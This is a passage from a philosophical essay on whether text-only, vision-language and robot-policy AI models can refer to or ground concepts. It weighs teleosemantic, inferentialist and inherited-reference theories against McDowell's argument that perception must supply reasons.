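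The second condition is harder to meet, because a model that learns only to predict the next word seems to be selected for tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer appeals to later training in which people rank a model's responses. Suppose a model gives two answers when asked for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Canberra", and raters prefer "Canberra". Developers use many such rankings to train a second network to predict what raters will prefer, then adjust the language model to score well with it. Changes that help the model say "Canberra" are kept because Canberra is the capital, so the internal states responsible acquire the function of carrying information about the capital. If the model later answers "Sydney", it has failed by a standard that concerns Australia and not only text.

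The weak point is that raters reward what they believe, so training will favour misconceptions that are common among them. One might therefore say that the states have the function of tracking raters' opinions. But a child who is rewarded for agreeing with her parents that whales are fish still uses the word "whale" to refer to whales. When raters check the facts, those facts shape their opinions, which then determine the rewards. It is therefore reasonable to say that training selects for states that track the facts, at least on matters that raters can check.

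Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about two other sources of reference. The first is text prediction. Researchers have found that models trained only on sequences of moves in a board game develop internal states that encode the position on the board, and that changing these states changes the moves the models predict. Learning to predict text may therefore select for states that track the game. The second source is a prompt that sets a task. GPT-3 was given a few colour names with their numerical codes and then produced good codes for colours it had not been shown. Whether such an answer succeeds depends on the colours, so the prompt may give the model's states a function that lasts only as long as the conversation. This second suggestion uses "selection" very loosely, since the model's weights don't change during the conversation.

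They claim very little about states that meet both conditions. In their view, a cell that represents an edge does not understand edges, and a language model's internal states do not understand what they represent either.

### Cameras and robot arms

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, images are not necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that images are sufficient. In their 2026 post on the paper, they write that a model with pixel input "still needs the right learning history" to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels. They consider CLIP a poor candidate because they do not think learning to match pictures with captions gives its states functions that involve the world.

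That verdict seems too harsh by their own standards. They allow that predicting moves can select for states that track a board, because the board explains the moves. The mug in front of the camera likewise explains both the blue patch in the photograph and the word "mug" in the caption. A state that carries information about the mug helps CLIP match the two, so training would presumably select it for doing so. CLIP would score just as well on captions that were false in a regular way, but the game model would also do just as well on a record of made-up games, so this is no reason to treat the two models differently.

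The theory has clearer consequences for a frozen language model with a trained projector. Caption training selects the projector's weights, so the visual tokens it produces may acquire the function of carrying information about mugs. The language model's weights do not change, so the states behind its word "mug" keep the history they had before caption training, whatever the word referred to then, and why. If developers later train the language model as well, those states acquire a new history in which describing the picture correctly mattered.

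Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same distinction for robots. In SayCan (2022), a language model breaks an instruction down into simple steps and a separate controller moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so they conclude that the body adds nothing to the model's reference. RT-2 (2023) is different because its developers further trained a vision-language model to produce the movements itself. Its states persist partly because they help the robot follow instructions. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the most interesting cases are now such models, including Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series, whose training combines perception with action and success.

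Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that it behaves successfully. If such tuning confers reference, the controller's states refer too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they don't claim that a system understands or has a mind because its states refer. But the objection shows how much their question differs from Harnad's, which is how words can mean something to the system that uses them.

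They also raise the possibility that a model's states are about something people have no word for. A state selected during training might track a feature that helps with prediction or reward but cuts across our categories. The state near "clocks" in the vector space would then refer to that feature rather than to clocks.

### Borrowed contact with the world

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, by Florin Cojocariu, a philosophy student in Bucharest, rejects the use of teleosemantics for language models. The paper, which appeared in May 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, starts from the theory's standard example, a frog that flicks its tongue at a passing fly. Frogs whose eyes responded to shadows or pellets went hungry, so evolution favoured eyes that respond to flies. The eye serves the same frog that starves if the eye gets things wrong.

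Cojocariu argues that a language model's training selects for acceptable text and relies on human raters' contact with the world rather than the model's own. A rater who marks an answer as false compares it with beliefs she formed through her own dealings with the world, but the model receives only a score.

He adds that a state can derive from contact with something without being in contact with it. The cell in the frog's eye stops firing when the fly goes away, but a trained model's state for "fire" would stay the same even if every fire on Earth went out. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring along a language model from Earth. Their words soon change meaning, and "outside" comes to mean a place where they would die. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

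Cojocariu's example of the settlers proves less than he wants. A newspaper printed on Earth would also give them bad advice, and its sentences would still be about fresh air. A sentence that is out of date is wrong about something, so it must still be about that thing. Present contact also cannot be required for every word, since most people's thoughts about uranium do not vary with any uranium. Cojocariu could reply, as Harnad does, that only a basic stock of words needs such contact.

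Cojocariu's argument has a gap when applied to vision-language models. If the mug is removed from the picture, the visual tokens change, much as the frog's cell stops firing. His objection about contact, the best he has against text-only models, therefore does not apply in the same way to a model receiving a live camera image. He excludes that model for a different reason, arguing that grounding comes from an organism's own successive encounters, from a particular place and with something at stake. A child has had many such encounters with dogs by the time she learns the word "dog", and the word attaches to what they left behind. In his view, training on large batches of data does not provide this history, so "adding a camera" gives the model only sensory data.

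He gives much less support for this claim. Even if nothing matters to a model, it isn't clear why something must matter to it for its words to refer. His account also makes grounding very hard to test, because he holds that no linguistic evaluation can distinguish real grounding from a good enough mastery of language.

### Inherited reference

Some philosophers think that we shouldn't start by looking for the right internal states. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a language model receives words that people have long used to refer to things, not bare strings of letters. Someone who has merely heard the name "Peano" can refer to the mathematician, even if nearly everything she believes about him is false, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to him. If a model's use of "Peano" belongs to the same chain, it refers to Peano too. On this view, perception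 plays a role only at the beginning of the chain, and anyone can do the perceiving.

Rhee (2026), a physicist at Sungkyunkwan University, accepts this in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* but argues that a chain from the word "Paris" to the city does not explain how a model can talk about Paris, France, in one conversation and Paris, Texas, in another. Rhee also thinks that the picture of a word hooking onto a thing is too simple for people, since nobody can look inside another speaker to find the hook. We judge that a speaker is referring to Paris because she distinguishes it from other places, answers questions about it, accepts corrections and can return to it later in the conversation. Rhee calls this whole pattern a referential profile.

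In people, perception and memory help make up the profile. Rhee holds that a language model has neither, but that training turns the traces such profiles leave in text into stable relations between vectors. He concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on language. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar position but concludes that a model has "access to the fruits of grounding" without being able to ground anything itself.

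The profile is useful because it gives researchers something to look for. If a model's states for the two cities separate when the context changes, and altering one of those states changes the model's later output, then the model is distinguishing the cities. But the profile doesn't explain why these states are about cities rather than about a way of writing about cities. Rhee still relies on the chain to explain that. His account also suggests that images could give a model another way to reidentify an object, one that doesn't depend on the object's name. For example, a model could recognize the Golden Gate Bridge in a photograph.

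### Meaning as inferential role

For inferentialists such as Brandom, a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a form of relational grounding, which connects words only to other words. That is not quite fair to Brandom or Sellars, whose theories also include the moves from seeing to speaking and from speaking to acting.

The three kinds of system differ in which of these moves they can make. A text-only model makes only the moves within language. A vision-language model can also go from a photograph to "That's a mug", which looks like a language-entry transition, so images have a definite role in an inferentialist account. A robot policy goes from "Pick up the mug" to a movement, so it also has something like a language-exit transition.

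In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa find that inferentialism suits language models. It explains meaning without starting from links between words and things, and a language model has no such links to start from. They also suggest that the standard of truth for a model's statements could be agreement among the people who use and train it.

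One difficulty is that the likely next words in a text often don't follow logically from the words before them. "Falling" is fairly likely after "The sky is", but nothing about the sky implies that it is falling. A model that had learned only which words go together would have learned both good and bad inferences. Later training on correct answers may help separate them, and the models that used "brick" to conclude that two squiggles matched had at least used a new word in reasoning. But an inferentialist needs the model to treat some inferences as correct, not just make them.

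On Brandom's account of assertion, a speaker who asserts that the mug is blue takes on a commitment. She must give a reason if asked, accept that the mug is coloured, and withdraw the claim if it turns out to be wrong. Other speakers keep track of what she is committed to and what she is entitled to say. Sambrotta (2026) denies that language models hold the commitments that real assertion requires. If Sambrotta is right, a model could get every inference about mugs right and still not assert anything about them.

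A researcher could test part of this by letting a model claim that a tie is green, showing it the same tie in daylight, and seeing whether it withdraws both the claim and any conclusions it drew from it, such as that the tie matches a green jacket. The researcher would also need to try saying "You're wrong" without evidence, because a model that gives way just as readily then is only being agreeable. Passing both tests would show that the model handles reasons properly within a conversation, but not that anything binds it afterwards. John would apply the lesson to other ties, whereas the same model in a new conversation normally starts again with the same weights and may repeat the claim. For an inferentialist who thinks commitments are a matter of how speakers treat one another, whether a model is bound by its claims may depend partly on whether people come to hold models to what they have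 said.

### Thinking without senses

David Chalmers asks about thought, while the others mostly ask about reference. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) he argues that there could be pure thinkers, beings that can think but have never been able to sense anything. An early version of the idea comes from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in mid-air who sees and hears nothing and cannot feel his own body. Avicenna held that this man would still be aware that he exists. A pure thinker could presumably also think about numbers and logic, since doing so doesn't seem to require senses.

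Chalmers accepts that there are limits to what a being without senses could think about. It is hard to see, for example, how it could have any idea of what red looks like. He concludes that one popular argument against thought in language models fails, because the fact that a system has no senses does not show that it has no thoughts, but he does not conclude that language models think.

Chalmers's argument is convincing for thoughts about arithmetic but less so for thoughts about physical objects such as mugs. A pure thinker with no contact with the world might think that some container exists, but nothing would make this a thought about the mug on a particular desk. A text-only model has an advantage over Avicenna's man because people tell it things. Whether text counts as a kind of sense is partly a matter of definition. Either way, text provides the testimony that Coelho Mollo and Millière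 rely on, so Chalmers's argument removes an obstacle to theories like theirs but does not replace them.

### What each theory asks of perception

The table applies the theories to three kinds of system, including some that their authors did not discuss.

| Theory | What perception has to do | Text-only model | Vision-language model | Robot policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Let the system recognize and handle what its basic words refer to | Not grounded | Recognizes but cannot handle | Could be grounded, if its abilities approach a person's |
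| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Nothing in particular; it is one source of information among others | Can refer after the right training | Images help only if training selects states for what they carry about the world | Training on successful action adds a further basis for reference |
| Cojocariu | Give an organism encounters in which something is at stake | Not grounded | Not grounded | Not grounded by training on batches of recordings |
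| Mandelkern and Linzen | Begin the chain, in some speaker or other | Refers by inheritance | The same | The same |
| Rhee | Enrich a profile that language can also supply | Derivative reference | A fuller profile | A fuller profile |
| Brandom | Prompt claims that have a role in reasoning | Has only the moves within language | Adds moves from pictures to claims | Adds moves from words to actions |
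| Chalmers | Nothing, for thought as such | Lack of senses does not rule out thought | The same | The same |

Only Harnad and Cojocariu make the system's own perception a condition of grounding, and both require something a still photograph cannot supply. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the same photograph of a mug could contribute to what one model's states refer to but not another's, because the models' training determines this. Brandom would look at what the models do with the claim "That's a mug" after making it. None of these theories requires that seeing the mug give the model a reason to believe the mug is there. Only Brandom's theory gives reasons a role, and in it they come from other claims.

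## Whether the argument against the Given applies to vision-language models

Unlike these theories, the argument against grounding by images requires seeing the mug to give the model a reason, because its first premise is that perception grounds concepts only if it gives reasons. The other two premises are that only conceptual experience gives reasons and that a model's visual input is nonconceptual.

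Nobody seems to have applied McDowell's account of perception to vision-language models in print, so we have to infer what he would conclude about them from what he wrote about people, frogs and brains.

### Nerves and pixels

Pixels are nonconceptual, but so are the signals a woman's retina sends to her brain when she looks at a mug. If nonconceptual signals at the start of the process ruled out grounding, nobody's concepts would be grounded in what they see. McDowell avoids this result because his conceptualism is about the woman's experience of the mug, not the signals in her optic nerve.

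McDowell explains the difference in *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), a reply to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In 1978 Dennett sketched a flow chart of the mind in which perceptual systems turn raw data into richer information and store it in a short-term memory, which feeds a system that produces speech. He suggested that people are conscious because they contain something organized like this. These parts of the chart look much like LLaVA, in which an encoder and a projector supply visual tokens to a language model, which produces words. If Dennett is right about people, a vision-language model may already have a rough version of what it takes to see a mug.

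McDowell answers with the example of a frog, whose visual system does little more than react to small moving specks. A scientist can describe that system as sending whatever controls the frog's movements a message that there is a speck in a certain place. McDowell accepts that science needs such descriptions, but points out that in them "the frog's eye talks to the frog's brain, not to the frog". The frog itself learns about the bug from its surroundings. When a bug moves, the frog notices something bug-like over there because its eyes work in this way.

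McDowell holds that the frog's visual system has no real content. It is what Dennett himself called a syntactic engine, which responds only to the structure of its inputs, whatever their source. Scientists have to describe it as if it interpreted signs of bugs to explain how the frog copes. Their description helps explain what enables the frog to see, but not what its seeing consists in. McDowell thinks the same of people, who know and understand a great deal even though a brain "knows nothing and understands nothing".

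Premise 3 is therefore true but irrelevant, because premise 2 is about experience, and visual tokens correspond to the signals in the woman's nerves. Those signals are nonconceptual too, but we can infer little from that about what she sees. We can infer just as little about what the model sees, if it sees anything, from the fact that its tokens are nonconceptual.

For the same reason, the sensible words that LatentLens found for most visual tokens do not show that the input is conceptual, so they do not refute the argument. McDowell would presumably treat the match with "clocks" as another as-if description. In *Nonconceptual Epicycles*, Sedivy (2006) defends conceptualism and thinks that people who find nonconceptual content in experience confuse what a state represents with the vehicle that carries it, as one might confuse a sentence with its ink. Anyone who reads concepts off a token's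 direction in vector space may be making a similar mistake.

A device for blind people illustrates how little the array itself determines what someone perceives. In the device Paul Bach-y-Rita describes in *Sensory Substitution and Qualia*, a television camera drives a 20-by-20 grid of vibrators against the user's back, turning a picture into a pattern of 400 points on the skin. Two trained blind people could use it to bat a ball that took about three and a half seconds to roll towards them. On average they did almost perfectly, though much less consistently than sighted people. Trained users experience objects as being in front of them, not on their skin, and still locate them correctly when the grid is moved from the back to the abdomen.

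The pattern on the skin is nonconceptual and far coarser than LLaVA's input, yet it allowed these people to perceive a ball. They already had the concept of a ball, so we cannot learn from the device whether such an array could help a system acquire concepts.

### What a model might pick up

McDowell decides what a frog sees by looking at how frogs live and how their eyes work. He settles on "something bug-like", which is enough for a frog's needs, because frogs eat bugs but their eyes react in the same way to any small moving speck.

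We can try the same method on a model. The experiments reveal a lot about its equipment, but its way of life is harder to identify. A model that answers questions about photographs does not move around in any environment, though its answers do show some competence. Several models answered that a five-legged horse had four legs, although their last layer retained information about the fifth. Their equipment might have supported the right answer, but their behaviour gives no reason to say that the models themselves had picked up the extra leg. A robot policy's behaviour provides more evidence. OpenVLA-OFT handled household objects reliably even in tasks where it ignored its instructions, so by the standard applied to frogs, it may pick up information about where those objects are.

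McDowell might not want to extend the method this far. He argues that even if a brain that had never had a body went through all the right motions, we would have no reason to think it had a mind. To those who say that things must at least seem a certain way to such a brain, he replies that they might as well say the same of an electronic calculator. The calculators of 1994 could not describe photographs, so the comparison alone proves little about current models. But the serious thought behind it is that having a mind involves living competently in an environment, and a model that only captions photographs does very little of that. This criticism concerns what the model does, and would apply equally to a model whose input consisted of sentences.

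McDowell also claims more than he needs to when he says that the content inside a frog is merely as-if. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that cells in the early visual system really represent edges, though such states alone probably do not amount to understanding. McDowell argues that the cells' activity has no content because it means nothing to the cells. But that activity can misrepresent an edge even if it means nothing to them. We can keep McDowell's distinction between the frog and its eye and still allow that both have content of some kind.

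### Reasons, reference and presence

Philosophers have argued most about premise 2. Peacocke lists himself, Evans, Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and several others as holding that perception has nonconceptual content, and McDowell, Sedivy and Brewer as opponents. Peacocke thinks such content can make a judgment rational, as the look of a tilted tile does for someone with the concept SQUARE. If he is right, premise 2 is false, but that does not show that models have reasons, because nonconceptual experience cannot give a model reasons if nothing looks any way to it.

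Premise 1 is doubtful if "grounds" means "makes refer". Sellars thought sensations could help connect "red" with red things without giving anyone a reason, and selection-based theories do not involve reasons either. As Macdonald explains in *The Two Natures*, McDowell thinks animals without language can be "on to things", and that a cat is genuinely aware of its prey. So he accepts that a creature can be in touch with something in the world without having reasons.

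McDowell can reply that premise 1 is about thought, and that cats do not think about their prey as people do. This restriction is fair, but it weakens the conclusion to the claim that images do not help a model have thoughts like ours about mugs. The model's word "mug" could still refer to mugs in one of the ways that other theories describe.

McDowell has another argument about perception, which concerns reference rather than justification. He objects that on Dennett's theory an experience is only a "presentiment", a thought that just comes to someone, like the sudden feeling that somebody is looking over her shoulder. Miguens (2010), in *A crítica de Mcdowell à concepção dennettiana da percepção*, illustrates Dennett's position with his example of wallpaper covered in hundreds of portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Nobody entering the room can look closely at every portrait, and Dennett says seeing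 the wallpaper is believing it is covered with Marilyns.

McDowell thinks that this leaves out the presence of what we see. Someone who looks at a cat and thinks "That cat is asleep" is thinking about that very cat. She could at best learn from a presentiment that some cat of a certain appearance in a certain place is asleep. A model's visual tokens may have the same limitation, since two mugs that look alike could produce the same tokens. But people can think about a particular person they have seen only in a photograph. The photograph came from that person and not from a twin, and a model's tokens likewise come from a particular object.

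Sedivy offers some evidence that seeing involves the things themselves. When she walks through a forest in autumn, she cannot keep the exact colours in mind even for an instant after she looks away. She argues that an inner copy of the scene should last a little longer, since the mind had the resources to maintain it while she was looking, and concludes that the leaves and their colours are part of the experience. A model's visual tokens remain available while it writes its answer, so they are much more like an inner copy. But the brain may also use an inner copy, one that fades unless light from the scene keeps renewing it. Sedivy's observation therefore suggests a difference between people and models, but it does not show that only people can think about a particular leaf.

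### A subject who can have reasons

McDowell's work supports a better case against models, one that doesn't need premise 3. As Macdonald explains, McDowell thinks that only a creature capable of critical thought can have reasons. It must be able to weigh its evidence and check whether its beliefs fit together. Otherwise, what seems to be a reason is only a cause. People gain these abilities by learning a language. A follower of McDowell could therefore say that images give reasons only to a subject who makes judgments, answers to criticism and has learned a language, and that models are not such subjects.

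This case would be just as strong against a text-only model, or against one that received an accurate description in place of every photograph. A description is already in words, but it gives a reason only to someone who understands it. So the case depends little on the rejection of the Given, which is about what the senses can supply.

Whether a model makes judgments is hard to tell. McDowell holds that a person can have an experience without endorsing it, as John did when he said that a tie only looked green. Computing probabilities for the next token is not obviously an endorsement, and neither is picking one. But no single event in a brain is obviously an endorsement either, so behaviour is probably a better guide. When Li and colleagues asked open models either what a picture showed or what is usually the case, the models often gave the answer to the other question. Those models, at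 least, could not reliably do what John does when he withholds endorsement.

Researchers can test more directly whether a model responds to criticism. Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to argue that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons if it can give reasons and ask for them, however complex its neural network is. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examined one answer from the language model Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad first made the model use more morally loaded terms, then asked it to suppose that research had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but did not clearly take back what it had said. This is weak evidence because it comes from one answer by one model, and the question did not involve an image.

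To have a picture as its reason, a model would also need some grasp of which answers the picture supports. McDowell imagines a visual system that adds to each message a note that the reported fact caused the message. The note would usually be true, but McDowell compares it to an expression of blind faith, because the system cannot distinguish true notes from false ones. A model that starts every answer with "In the image, I can see" may be doing the same thing. Researchers could test this by replacing some photographs with blank images. If the model claimed to see a mug only when the photograph had affected its answer, that would be some evidence that it distinguishes what it has seen from what it has guessed.

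The requirement of growing into a language is less convincing. McDowell mentions upbringing mainly to show that responding to reasons is not supernatural. He compares it to the development of secondary sexual characteristics, another part of growing up. This explains how people come to respond to reasons, but it doesn't rule out other things coming to do so in another way. A model trained on trillions of words and on human raters' corrections has had at least some introduction to a language.

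Macdonald thinks that biology can narrow the gap McDowell sees between reasons and the rest of nature, since a function that selection produces already sets a kind of norm. Macdonald counts the reinforcement of behaviour as a form of selection, and training a model with rewards could count too. But the colour sensor in John's shop, for example, can fail to perform its function without being able to recognize the failure.

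### Adding vision to a finished language model

Joining an encoder to a frozen language model resembles a picture of the mind that Matthew Boyle, a philosopher sympathetic to McDowell, criticises in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012). Theories of this kind explain perception and desire without mentioning reasons, then add reason as a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. Boyle argues that they face two problems: explaining how reason can interact in the right way with capacities that are independent of it, and explaining why a rational subject may call the animal whose perceptions she oversees "I" and not "it". He prefers a "transformative" view, on which being rational changes what perception itself is.

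Boyle writes about people, so applying his criticism to models is again a reconstruction. The order is also reversed, since these models start with language and gain vision later. But an additive theory is defined mainly by treating the two capacities as independent, and in these models they clearly are, because the encoder and the language model each work without the other. The projector passes information from the encoder to the language model, which may still use it badly. Fu and colleagues often got better answers directly from an encoder's vectors than from the complete model.

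A version of Boyle's question about "I" and "it" also arises for vision-language models. A frozen language model learned the words "I can see" from what people wrote about their own seeing. Adding a projector may lead it to use those words about a photograph, but this does not settle whether the model sees anything or only processes data about the photograph.

Even this design is not always purely additive, since CLIP, unlike DINOv2, learned from captions. Joint training makes the two capacities even less independent, because the same layers learn to process both words and pictures. Learning words can also change how a model uses what it sees. For example, Shahgir and colleagues' models got better at matching squiggles after learning names for them.

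Joint training still leaves some separation. In LLaVA-1.5 the visual tokens come before the question, and each position receives information only from earlier ones, so asking about the mug cannot change the tokens for the mug. Training on many other questions has, however, affected how the model computes them.

Boyle claims that reason transforms perception. Joint training can make vision and language depend on each other without making the model rational. A jointly trained model is less open to the charge of being additive, but it still has to meet McDowell's conditions for having reasons.

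The transformative view may also be wrong. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a critique of it, argues that if other animals do not perceive in exactly the same sense as people, they do not perceive at all. Since cats do perceive, this would count against Boyle and McDowell. They can answer that cats and people both perceive, but in different forms. If the critique is right, though, building perception and reasoning separately and then connecting them is not necessarily a mistake.

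### Fazi and Denson on synthesis

McDowell uses Kant's idea of synthesis, the mind's combining of many representations into one, to explain how we see a single bird and not just a red patch and a crest. In 2024 the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argued that language models also perform a synthesis. She thinks a model combines its representations into a coherent whole and so builds a world of its own, although it has no access to the world outside.

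In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson agrees that models perform a synthesis but rejects the separate world. He relies on Davidson's argument that we could not recognize something as a language if we could translate none of it. We also need a background of agreement to identify a mistake. When a model invents a book, we can call this a hallucination only because we take most of what it writes to be about our world. Denson concludes that models do refer to our world, indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text.

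He adds that synthesis does not require a self. When someone walks around a tree, her successive views combine before she reflects on them, and he thinks this is a better analogy for what happens in a language model.

Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that she too meant the unity of a structure, not of a self. She says a hallucination is an error only for the people who read it, since for the model it is just a probable continuation. Because people and models exchange text but not necessarily its meaning, she counts three worlds: ours, the model's and one we might share.

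Fazi's position is open to McDowell's complaint about coherentism. If a model's representations only have to fit together, it is unclear what makes them represent anything, even a world of the model's own. Denson's position avoids this problem, but his argument is about how we interpret models. A customer in the tie shop can interpret the parrot's "That's green" as a remark about a tie, and even notice that it is wrong, although the parrot means nothing by it. To show that a model itself refers, Denson has to appeal to the link through the writers of its training text, which is much the same as inherited reference.

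Denson and Fazi disagree mainly about language models, and images affect both arguments. Denson says that in a multimodal model the language model supplies the concepts. This fits a frozen language model better than one that learned from words and pictures together. Fazi relies on the claim that models have no access to anything outside themselves, but a vision-language model's internal states vary with what is in front of the camera. Its training also favours captions that fit the picture, so if its caption gives a five-legged horse four legs, the caption is wrong by the standard of that training as well as by its readers' standard.

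The kinds of synthesis Fazi and Denson describe would not give a model reasons in McDowell's sense, because nobody is accountable for them. On McDowell's account, the birdwatcher's ability to see the red bird as one thing is tied to her ability to judge that it is red and to say why she thinks so.

### Verdicts on three designs

The table gives likely verdicts on a text-only model, a frozen language model with a projector, and a model trained on images and text from the start. Coelho Mollo and Millière have argued that language models can refer, but the rest of their row and all the other rows are reconstructions.

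For Sellars, whether the argument applies depends largely on what visual tokens can do. deVries (2011), in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, calls Sellars's account of perceptual experience a two-component analysis, with sensation and thought as the components. Visual tokens might play part of the role of sensations, because they vary with the colours and shapes in a picture and affect what the model writes.

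| | Text only | Projector and frozen language model | Images and text from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDowell | Its words have meanings in English, but it has no thoughts of its own | Images give it no reasons, because it is not a subject who can have them | The same, unless it can judge and answer for its judgments |
| Sellars | Connects "red" with red things only through people | Visual tokens can help connect "red" with red things, but do not amount to knowledge | The connection can also affect how it learns "red"; knowledge would require recognizing its own reliability |
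| Brandom | Can make moves within language if it can take on commitments | Can also make observation reports if it masters the inferences | The same |
| Peacocke | Has no experience that could make "That's square" rational | Images give it reasons only if it has experiences and the concept SQUARE | The same |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Can refer after suitable training | Visual tokens may come to refer, but the states behind its words keep their earlier history | Training on images can help determine what the states behind its words refer to |

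Whether a model uses a frozen language model or trains on images from the start matters most to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and somewhat to Sellars. McDowell would ask whether the model judges, Brandom whether it takes on commitments, and Peacocke whether it has experiences, and neither design guarantees any of these. McDowell could even rate a large frozen language model that defends and corrects its claims about a photograph above a small model that trained on images from the start but can't defend or correct its claims.
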